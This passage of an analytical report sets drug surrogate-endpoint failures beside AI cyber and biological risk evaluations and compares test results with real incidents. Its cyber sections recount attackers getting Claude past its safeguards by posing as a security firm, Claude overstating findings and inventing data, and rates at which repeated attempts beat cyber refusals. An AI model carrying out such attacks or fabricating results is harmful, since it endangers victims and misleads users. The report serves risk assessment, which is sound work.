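| RIBBON-1, second group | Anthracycline or taxane | Yes | 1.2 months |
| MERiDiAN | Paclitaxel | Yes | 2.2 months |

None of the first three trials found a significant gain in overall survival. When researchers pooled their 2,447 patients, median survival was 26.7 months with bevacizumab and 26.4 months without it.

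An FDA advisory committee voted 12 to 1 in July 2010 against keeping bevacizumab's approval for breast cancer, and the FDA withdrew it in November 2011. *A randomized phase III double-blind placebo-controlled trial of first-line chemotherapy and trastuzumab* attributes the withdrawal to a lack of evidence of longer survival and concern about toxicity. The drug stayed on sale for other cancers. European regulators considered largely the same trials but kept the approval for breast cancer in combination with paclitaxel.

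### Why off-target harm explains bevacizumab poorly

Bevacizumab had serious side effects, including high blood pressure, bleeding and holes in the bowel. Most of these probably came from its intended mechanism, blocking VEGF, which healthy blood vessels also need. In E2100, 6 of the 363 patients who received bevacizumab (1.7%) died from side effects, too few to have cancelled a large gain in survival. Even if each lost 25 months of life, the average loss across the group would be less than half a month.

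A simpler explanation is that the benefit was never as large as E2100 suggested. MERiDiAN tested the same drugs, and its bevacizumab patients did about as well as those in E2100, with a median of 11.0 months, but its control group did much better than E2100's, at 8.8 months. E2100's control group may have done unusually badly, or patients treated a decade later may have been healthier. Gupta (2010), in *Progression-free or overall… That is the question…*, adds that the E2100 investigators stopped early, after 65% of the planned events. Trials that stop early because of a good result tend to exaggerate the benefit.

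Doctors in E2100 also knew who was receiving bevacizumab, which could have influenced when they judged that a tumour had grown. This is unlikely to explain most of the difference, because independent reviewers who read the scans without knowing the treatments found a similar gain.

These patients typically live for more than a year after their cancer starts growing again, which also makes a gain in overall survival harder to detect. Suppose chemotherapy alone holds the cancer back for an average of 9 months and patients then live for another 18. A drug adds 2.2 months to the first period and does not affect the second. Assume also that the monthly risk of progression is constant, as is the monthly risk of death afterward. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain, a trial needs about 330 patients in each group if it measures progression-free survival. It needs about 1,400 if it measures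 overall survival, because variation in the long second period obscures the difference.

Later treatment can also hide a survival benefit. *Bevacizumab and Breast Cancer* reports that about 40% of patients in AVADO and 60% in RIBBON-1 received bevacizumab after their cancer had progressed. If this helped patients in the placebo groups, the survival difference would shrink. However, E2100 did not allow patients in its control group to switch to bevacizumab. In that trial, the drug delayed tumour growth by six months and extended life by at most a few months. Median survival was 26.7 months with bevacizumab and 25.2 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

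Some animal studies suggest that tumours can grow back faster after treatment that blocks VEGF. If that happened in patients, bevacizumab would have delayed progression but shortened survival afterwards. The trials don't show whether this happened.

Results for two newer breast cancer drugs suggest that even a large gain in progression-free survival does not reliably predict longer overall survival. Palbociclib and ribociclib block the same two proteins, and in similar groups of patients they extended median progression-free survival by 10.3 and 9.3 months, respectively. Ribociclib lengthened median overall survival by about 12 months, while palbociclib's gain of 2.7 months could have been due to chance. Investigators lost track of many patients in the palbociclib trial, so the true difference between the drugs may be smaller.

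### Which failures were visible early

| Drug | What the marker missed | Earliest warning |
|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | A hormone effect that did not depend on CETP | A small rise in blood pressure in early trials |
| Rosiglitazone | Fluid retention caused by the receptor that lowers blood sugar | Swelling in trials before approval |
| Bevacizumab | Survival, which hardly changed when tumours grew more slowly | A large trial in which tumours shrank but patients did not live longer |

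Rosiglitazone's effect on heart failure was the easiest to foresee. In trials before approval, 4.8% of patients on the drug had swelling from retained fluid, compared with 1.3% on placebo. Doctors already knew extra fluid is dangerous for people with weak hearts, so they could suspect a problem without data from thousands of patients. The possible increase in heart attacks was much harder to detect, and even the RECORD trial was too small to confirm or exclude it.

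When the FDA approved bevacizumab, it already knew that neither the first trial nor E2100 had found a gain in survival, which was the main warning. An advisory committee had voted 5 to 4 against approval in December 2007. The FDA could not know that the gain in progression-free survival would shrink in later trials, and it sensibly required more trials to address that uncertainty.

Pfizer knew that torcetrapib raised blood pressure, and tests in animals or on hormone-producing cells could have traced this to aldosterone before the main trial. This was a real warning, but a rise of a few mmHg gave no reason to expect 58% more deaths. Imaging would not have revealed the danger either. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* describes a two-year trial in which torcetrapib raised systolic pressure by 2.8 mmHg and did not slow the thickening of artery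 walls. These results suggested that the drug was ineffective, not that it was lethal.

*Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* later tested whether stored blood samples from ILLUMINATE could have revealed torcetrapib's harm earlier. A risk score based on nine blood proteins had worsened within three months in patients taking the drug. The researchers already knew that torcetrapib was harmful, so the score still needs to be tested on drugs whose effects are not yet known.

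## Real cyberattacks as a check on tests of AI hacking ability

Trials that counted heart attacks and deaths showed researchers what they had missed by measuring cholesterol and blood sugar. Among the dangers of AI, cyberattacks come closest to allowing a similar check. Criminals and state-backed groups already use AI models to break into computers, so researchers can compare what models do in tests with what attackers use them to do. These break-ins are precursors to a worse outcome, such as a long loss of power or water across a region.

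### What the tests measure

In one kind of test, a model looks for flaws in software. The evaluation company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on real software and devices. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers, that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Some were in widely used software and mobile devices. Irregular is withholding the details while it notifies the parties concerned, so outsiders cannot yet judge how serious the flaws are.

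In the other kind of test, a model attacks a practice network called a cyber range. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds these from simulated computers whose weaknesses form a chain of steps. In its first two ranges, the model starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI later built harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

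| Range | Network | Results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small and weakly defended, with a 32-step attack | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Small and undefended | The later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | Stronger security, with no deliberately planted way in | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none |

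The Zero Energy results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, its success rate on this network is above about 78% with 95% confidence. On The Last Ones, each model made ten attempts, and the 95% confidence intervals run from 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview and from 7% to 65% for GPT-5.5. These intervals are too wide to establish which model was better.

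According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. But no security team was watching, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start. AISI had also disabled the model's safeguards, so the test measured its underlying ability rather than what a member of the public could get it to do. AISI has not published Zero Energy results for other companies' models yet.

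AISI also estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long human experts would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, which means growth of about 5.9 times a year instead of 2.8. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the projections.

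OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a suitably equipped model at this level can find zero-days in many well-defended systems and work out how to use them, without needing human direction at every stage. The results from Irregular and AISI support this rating, which is not independent evidence because OpenAI was assessing its own model.

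### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described an operation that the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers told Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were testing defences. According to a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself.

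Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic said that Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented data, which made the attackers' work harder. Outside security researchers complained that the company had published no technical traces that others could check, and some doubted that Claude had been as independent as reported. Anthropic could see what the attackers asked and what Claude did, so it was better placed to describe Claude's part than to know what happened inside the victims' networks.

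This campaign took place months before any model had finished The Last Ones. That was possible because people could step in during the campaign, whereas the test requires a model to complete every step alone. If a model has a 90% chance of completing each of 32 steps, it will finish the whole attack unaided only about 3% of the time (0.9³²), but a person helping it would need to take over only about three steps. A model that scores low when working alone can therefore still greatly help a skilled attacker, and an uplift study would be more likely to detect this.

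### Attacks reported in 2026

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) noted that attackers were using new AI-enabled malware in live operations, as well as using AI to save time. By May 2026, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift to "industrial-scale" use. The group draws on incidents investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, and on activity involving Gemini, Google's AI model.

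*Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced that Google had, for the first time, identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that Google believes AI helped develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented this, which would make the case a near miss. However, Google inferred that AI was involved, and nobody can know how much damage the attack would have done.

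The largest change came in the autumn. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September. Attackers were using free "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let AI models look for weaknesses and attack them with little or no human direction. Security professionals had developed such tools to test their own organisations' defences. One framework, ARTEX, was reportedly behind an intrusion at the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

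None of the weaknesses were new, and the NCSC said the frameworks gave attackers nothing a typical attacker could not already obtain. It still called them "an uplift in capability", because they are faster, cheaper and more thorough than people working without them. They are also noisy, which makes them fairly easy to detect for now.

The clearest cases of attacks on essential services were in Switzerland. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that the country's cybersecurity agency confirmed five attacks by AI agents in late November. Four succeeded, including two of the three against operators of critical infrastructure, which includes electricity, water and telecommunications. There was no major disruption. The agency did not name the victims or the attackers. Its first notice had said that the agents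 succeeded in every known case, and the agency did not explain the discrepancy.

In the same week, Italy's national incident response team described campaigns in which AI agents broke into a large number of systems within a few hours. The team had observed some of these attacks directly. Other cases in late 2026 also involved fast or automated attacks:

- Google and Mandiant found a framework that wrote and launched attacks on flaws for which fixes already existed, with no human involvement, according to Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*.
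- Microsoft linked another framework, CyberStrikeAI, to an intrusion at an internet provider. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that the attackers reached subscriber records and compromised three servers within 13 minutes.
- India's national response team warned of AI-assisted attacks that had caused unauthorised payments, as described in The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

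The Swiss intrusions are the closest of these to a catastrophic outcome, but nobody can score them the way a nuclear analyst would score a failed generator. The attackers may have wanted only information, or the computers they entered may not have been connected to the equipment that supplies power or water. It is also possible that the defenders were about to lose control of that equipment, which would make the intrusions near misses. Without knowing what stopped the attackers, analysts cannot estimate the probability of the remaining steps.

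### The public record of attacks

The most useful public count is *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website built by the security writer Daniel Miessler. It lists published reports of attacks in which people used AI or are credibly suspected of using it.

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
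| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

In the other 197 cases, AI only assisted a person. These include frauds that used imitated voices or faces, which have little to do with the skills that cyber ranges test. The last column is therefore better than the total for comparison with the tests, and it has grown faster.

The site lists 146 of its 289 entries as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as only suspected. Only 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers. According to the site, its count covers attacks that people noticed and wrote up. At the 2026 pace, it would list about 200 attacks for the year, 2.5 times the 2025 figure. If investigators had gone from recognising AI in 20% of AI-assisted attacks to recognising it in 50%, the count would have grown by the same factor with no change in the number of attacks.

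### How well tests and events match

No published study has tested whether models with higher cyber ratings appear in more serious incidents. This is hard to test from the public record, because only 119 of the 289 cases (41%) include the model's name. For the attacks of autumn 2026, the agencies mostly named frameworks, which can run on different models.

Even a complete list of models would need adjusting for how many people use each one. Suppose one model has 100 times as many users as another but is half as useful to each attacker. It would appear in about 50 times as many incidents, so a simple count would wrongly rank it as more useful to attackers. A proper comparison would also need a common measure of harm and information about the safeguards in place at the time.

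The dates are easier to compare:

| Period | Test or rating | Events |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks doubles every 8 months | Anthropic reports the espionage campaign |
| April and May 2026 | Mythos Preview finishes The Last Ones | Google reports industrial-scale use of AI by attackers |
| September 2026 | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical | The rise in AI-assisted attacks begins in Britain |
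| November and December 2026 | AISI reports that two models solved Zero Energy | Switzerland confirms attacks on critical infrastructure |

The NCSC attributes much of the attackers' lower cost to free frameworks, combined either with cheap open models that anyone can download or with access bought from illegal resellers. The resellers may provide some stronger models, but the NCSC did not single out GPT-6 Astra, even though the timing in September suggests that it caused the rise.

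Open models may have caught up with an earlier generation of closed models around the time of the attacks. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap also applied to Mythos Preview, open models would have reached its level between about August and November 2026. AISI warned, however, that its finding could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the latest jumps in ability. Many of the attacks also relied on careless mistakes, such as missing passwords, which a weaker model could exploit.

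The rise is therefore modest evidence that the tests measured something real. Suppose the rise was 90% likely if open models had become much better at hacking, and 60% likely if they had not but the free frameworks had become popular anyway. The likelihood ratio would then be only 1.5.

Official forecasts got the general direction right. In 2025 the NCSC said that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws and increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes. The attacks reported in autumn 2026 match this prediction well, although it was one of the safer ones to make. In early November 2026, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecast AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. Swiss operators had reported such attacks by the end of that month. This suggests that two years was not a cautious estimate, although it does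 not refute a forecast about Britain.

A lack of reported attacks can also reflect a delay in reporting. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC said that a marked rise had begun in September. Anyone who took the lack of an observed rise that month as evidence that the tests had exaggerated the danger would have been misled by the delay.

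In a few events, a known model reached a real target. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta gained access to real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that industry critics blame many such episodes on the companies' own security lapses. These episodes are better evidence that a model can act outside a practice network than that it can get past good defences.

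### Why cyber is the easiest domain to check

Attackers try constantly, and an attack framework can make many attempts at once, so a study could in principle compare hundreds of successful and failed cyberattacks within a year. Biological attacks are so rare that there may be none to compare. Most harm from an intrusion is also recoverable. A company can rebuild its servers and restore its records, so society can learn from failures that would be unacceptable in other fields.

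AI companies keep logs of how people use their models, and investigators sometimes recover the attackers' instructions to the model or find malicious software that contacts an AI model while it runs. This evidence can show which steps the AI performed and where a person intervened. With only a count of victims, investigators could not separate the AI's contribution from the attacker's skill.

Defensive work also provides a check, and it requires no attack. When a model reports a flaw, the software's maker can confirm that it exists, judge its severity and release a fix. Researchers can then test whether a model's score predicts how many serious flaws it finds in software that nobody prepared for the test. Irregular's results are a start, but a good comparison would need to run many models on the same software with equal budgets and count false alarms.

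Confirmed flaws still measure only an early step in an attack. An attacker also has to reach a system with the flaw, avoid being stopped and find a way to cause harm. The Record reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of fixes for newly discovered flaws. A large wave would confirm that models are good at finding flaws, but the number of victims would depend on how quickly organisations installed the fixes.

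### What distorts the comparison

Attackers have no reason to reveal that they used AI, and victims may be unable to tell. The Italian team found that each action by an AI agent can look like ordinary traffic, so defenders have to examine the timing, volume and order of many actions. If later frameworks become harder to detect, as the NCSC warns they might, recorded attacks could fall while actual attacks increase.

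Each AI company sees mainly how people use its own models. Anthropic published another misuse report in September 2026 that names 37 groups, but a company that investigates misuse and publishes its findings will seem to have a more dangerous product than one that does neither. Open models have no central log because people can run them on their own computers. The attacks that the NCSC finds most common may therefore be the hardest to trace to a model.

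The number of AI hacking tools is not a substitute for the number of attacks. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) lists 154 open-source frameworks, many of which may never have harmed anyone. *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. About 90% of them first appeared after the code-sharing site GitHub removed the framework. This is good evidence that the removal did not stop ARTEX from spreading, but it does not show how many attackers use it, because one person can run several panels and some may belong to defenders.

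Restrictions on the strongest models weaken the link between a model's hacking ability and its use in real attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attackers use Astra less than a weaker model, the safeguards may be working, and the test of Astra's ability may still be right. It is also uncertain how well the safeguards hold up against repeated attempts. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. But real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk.

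Defenders are improving at the same time, often with the same models. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a month and 5% succeed, for 50 intrusions. AI then triples the number of attempts, but faster repairs cut the success rate to 1.5%, for 45 intrusions. Anyone counting only intrusions would conclude that AI had not helped attackers. Test results can also prompt defenders to improve. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience. If they do and few attacks follow, the warning will look mistaken even if it was right.

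## Why biological weapons offer so few events to check AI assessments against

Historians know of very few groups outside governments that have tried to cause mass casualties with a disease or toxin, whereas criminals and spies attack computers every day. No publicly known biological attack has involved an AI model. Researchers therefore assess the biological risk from AI models mainly through substitutes, such as virology exams and trials in which beginners do harmless laboratory work with or without AI.

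### Three cases since 1984

In September 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants with salmonella, as *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts. They hoped to keep local people from voting in a county election. The attack made 751 people ill and killed nobody.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and plenty of money, tried several times in the early 1990s to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo. Investigators have not confirmed any illness from these attempts, and at least some of the anthrax was a harmless vaccine strain. The cult did kill people with a chemical weapon, the nerve gas sarin, which it released in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

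In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at a US Army laboratory. Ivins died before prosecutors could bring charges, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

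Most other known plots ended much earlier, because the plotters could not obtain or produce anything usable or because police arrested them. Aum's failure suggests that money and science degrees are not enough without practical skill and competent organisation. Only one of the three cases killed anyone with a biological agent, and it was probably the work of a professional with access to a specialised laboratory.

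Three cases are too few to estimate how often such attempts succeed, and the known attempts are not a fair sample. Health officials in Oregon at first blamed restaurant workers for the salmonella outbreak. They learned that it was deliberate about a year later, after Rajneesh publicly accused his former aides. The police discovered Aum's biological attacks only after the sarin attack led them to investigate the cult. An attack that makes nobody ill may leave no trace, so the success rate among known attempts is probably higher than the true rate.

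GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to compensate for the shortage of cases by dividing an attack into stages, much as nuclear analysts do with an event tree. GovAI estimates the model's six parameters from past bioterrorism, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts. Nobody has records of these stages comparable to those for reactor equipment, so the result depends heavily on expert judgment.

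### How little a quiet period shows

By the rule of three, if no attack occurs in the six months after a model's release, the true rate could still be as high as about six attacks a year. After ten years without an attack, it could still be as high as 0.3 a year. Six months without an attack therefore rules out only rates above about six a year, which hardly anyone expects from any model.

Plausible rates are much lower, so the absence of an event is even less informative. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists about the risk of a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The respondents' median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%.

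Suppose AI raised that risk tenfold, to 3% a year. The chance of five quiet years would fall only from 98.5% to 86%, so five quiet years would have a likelihood ratio of 0.87. It would take about 110 quiet years to bring the ratio down to 0.05.

The longer an attack takes to prepare, the less time a model has had to contribute to one. If preparation takes two years, a model released 30 months ago has had only six months in which its help could have led to an attack. AI companies replace their models much more often than every two years, so by the time the absence of attacks is evidence about one model, people are using stronger ones. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) notes that four new frontier models appeared while a single laboratory trial was running.

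Safeguards also make the absence of attacks weaker evidence that the model itself is harmless. Suppose a model without safeguards would lead to an average of one attack a year, and safeguards prevent 95% of these attacks. The safeguards raise the chance of a year without attacks from 37% to 95%, which is almost as high as with a harmless model. If a company took such a year as proof that the model had never been dangerous and removed the safeguards, the average would rise to one attack a year.

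### Events on the way to an attack

Several kinds of event could give earlier evidence than an attack. The table applies the three questions from the opening section to each.

| Event | Is it on the path to an attack? | Is the chance of the remaining steps known? | Is the record complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI model refuses or flags a request | Sometimes, but students and vaccine researchers ask similar questions | No | No. Each company sees only its own users, and nobody keeps a central log for open models |
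| An AI company bans an account | More often, because staff have usually looked into it, but the user's purpose may stay unclear | No | No. It depends on how hard the company looks and what it publishes |
| A DNA supplier receives a suspicious order | Yes, if the buyer wants the DNA for a weapon, but not every attack would need such an order | No | No. Some suppliers do not screen orders, and screening can miss dangerous ones |
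| The police arrest a plotter | Usually, and a court may test the evidence of intent | Only roughly, from a few past plots | No. Governments may keep details secret, and the police miss some plots |
| A laboratory has an accident | Rarely, since most laboratories do legitimate work | Not for a deliberate attack | No. Reporting rules differ between countries |

None of these events is as informative as a failed generator at a nuclear plant. An arrest is the most informative of them, but it may reveal nothing about AI unless investigators recover the plotter's conversations with a model. Laboratory accidents help estimate the risk of an accidental outbreak but have little bearing on whether an AI model helps attackers.

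Flagged requests are the most common kind of event, but they are hard to interpret because attackers are rare. Suppose 10,000 researchers ask a model for advanced help with pathogens in a year, and one of them intends harm. A filter flags 90% of harmful users and 2% of legitimate ones, a likelihood ratio of 45. It would still flag about 200 legitimate researchers, so a flagged researcher would have about a 1 in 220 chance of intending harm.

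DNA orders are becoming a worse source of evidence. Suppliers screen orders by comparing them with databases of known pathogens and toxins. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls this approach "increasingly insufficient". AI could weaken it further, and some companies test whether their models can help a customer evade screening. If a model could do this well, suppliers might flag fewer orders even as the danger grew.

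### The cases Anthropic reported in 2026

The best-documented AI cases come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report includes five case studies of biological research, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases.

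In May 2026, a scientist asked Claude for help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes. The scientist wanted to make the virus more harmful, and Anthropic could tell the work would take place at a military research institute. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* describes two other cases, one involving similar research on bird flu and the other involving a catalogue of toxins from animal venom.

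The headlines overstated the evidence. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes the cases as scientists using AI "to develop biological weapons". Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who read the report before publication, called them "chilling examples" of state weapons developers using AI. But Anthropic said it could not determine whether the research was legitimate, according to Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon.

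Klein's reading fits the facts better. The scientists evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work, which is suspicious. But anyone in a blocked country has to evade the restrictions to use Claude at all, and a vaccine researcher whose questions keep triggering a filter also has a reason to reword them. The military institute is stronger evidence, although armies also study diseases to protect their own troops.

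The cases show that trained scientists sought AI help with research that could make pathogens more dangerous, but not how much Claude helped, because nobody knows what the scientists would have achieved without it. Anthropic also withheld the names, institutions, countries and most of the biological agents, so outsiders cannot find out whether the research continued after the bans.

The cases involved Anthropic's less capable models, so they also cannot be used to check assessments of its strongest ones. Anthropic found no biological misuse of its stronger models, Fable and Mythos. Stricter safeguards may have deterred people from misusing them, or the company may have missed some misuse.

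The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the company's biological filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside firms had vetted these contractors, so few of them are likely to have been attackers. But the lack of blocked requests from this group is not evidence of good behaviour, because the filters were off.

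### Virology exams

Because there are so few events to study, developers rely on surrogates. One surrogate, the Virology Capabilities Test, consists of the kind of troubleshooting questions that come up in a virology laboratory, some with images. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR.

Such exams were more useful when models did badly, because a model that could not answer basic questions about viruses was unlikely to be much help to an attacker. A high score is weaker evidence of danger than a low score is of safety, since a model may know the answers and still be unable to guide a beginner through weeks of laboratory work.

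A novice also has to get the knowledge out of the model. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with an expert comparison, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so novices often failed to get the models' best answers.

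### Active Site's laboratory trial

Active Site, a non-profit, tested whether this advantage carries over to physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

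The tasks were harmless but resembled steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that does not cause disease. Staff gave participants goals and safety training but no instructions. The judges did not know which participants had used AI.

| Measure | Internet and AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
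|---|---|---|
| Median forecast for completing all three core tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 people (5.2%) | 5 people (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The main result was a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI may therefore have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The trial was too small for tasks this hard. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

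By a rough calculation from the final counts, the trial's result was about 2.4 times as likely if AI had no effect as if it doubled the odds of success. The result was almost five times as likely if AI had no effect as if it raised the odds by as much as the median forecaster expected. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large effect and weak evidence against a moderate one.

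Other measures were more favourable to AI. The AI group succeeded at the cell-growing task about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the other group. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps come in sequence and a few people who start well will put their group ahead at many later steps.

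The models were most useful for tasks with a standard procedure. They often gave wrong answers when participants had to choose particular DNA fragments and materials, and beginners could not easily spot the errors. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

### Newer trials of planning

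A larger study from Amazon in July 2026 tested written plans rather than physical work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) recruited 527 non-experts to plan imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and about 140 of them worked on biology. Some had only a search engine, some had an unreleased AI model from the start, and some wrote a plan without AI and then revised it with AI. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

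The model did not materially improve the biological plans. It did improve the radiological ones, so the method could detect an effect, and Amazon changed the model and retested it before release. But an improvement counted only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. A model could therefore make biological plans somewhat better without meeting all three criteria.

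The experts estimated how likely the biological plans written with AI were to cause at least 100 casualties, and their average estimates were as low as 2.6%. Gupta and colleagues compared such estimates with how often known historical attempts had led to real attacks. This comparison uses real outcomes, but they come from the same sparse historical record. Nobody carried out the plans, so there is no way to check whether the 2.6% estimate was right.

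The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense reached a more worrying conclusion from other planning trials, in which people with modest scientific training produced significantly stronger plans with a frontier model. The two findings are compatible because the trials used different models and standards, and because a plan can be significantly better and still not be good enough to work.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a planning trial that compared the company's new Beam model with an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither gives novices material help, but it also said that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, and that the trial produced no statistically significant result. These limitations are reasons to draw no conclusion from the trial. Comparing two models also cannot show how much either one helps relative to the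 internet alone. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

### How exams and trials could mislead

Exam scores may exaggerate the danger for the same reason that a laboratory marker can exaggerate a drug's benefit. A model may greatly improve one step, such as finding information, while other steps still stop the attacker. Active Site's trial supports this concern, since models that outscored most virologists on an exam gave novices little measurable help with laboratory work.

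The trial was also easier than a real attempt. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials. The participants did not have to hide from the police or combine the tasks into one continuous process, and they used models without safety filters, which most people cannot do.

The trial could also understate the danger for other reasons. Participants had eight weeks, while a determined attacker could take years. Many used the models poorly, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine. The models are more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

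An average success rate can hide a large effect on the most able participants. Suppose that AI doubles the success rate of the most able 5%, from 20% to 40%, and does nothing for the others, who succeed 5% of the time. The overall rate would rise only from 5.75% to 6.75%, which a trial of 153 people could not detect. If attackers tend to come from the most able group, AI would still have doubled the danger. Hong and colleagues found no group that benefited more than others, but only the cell-growing task had enough successes for them to check.

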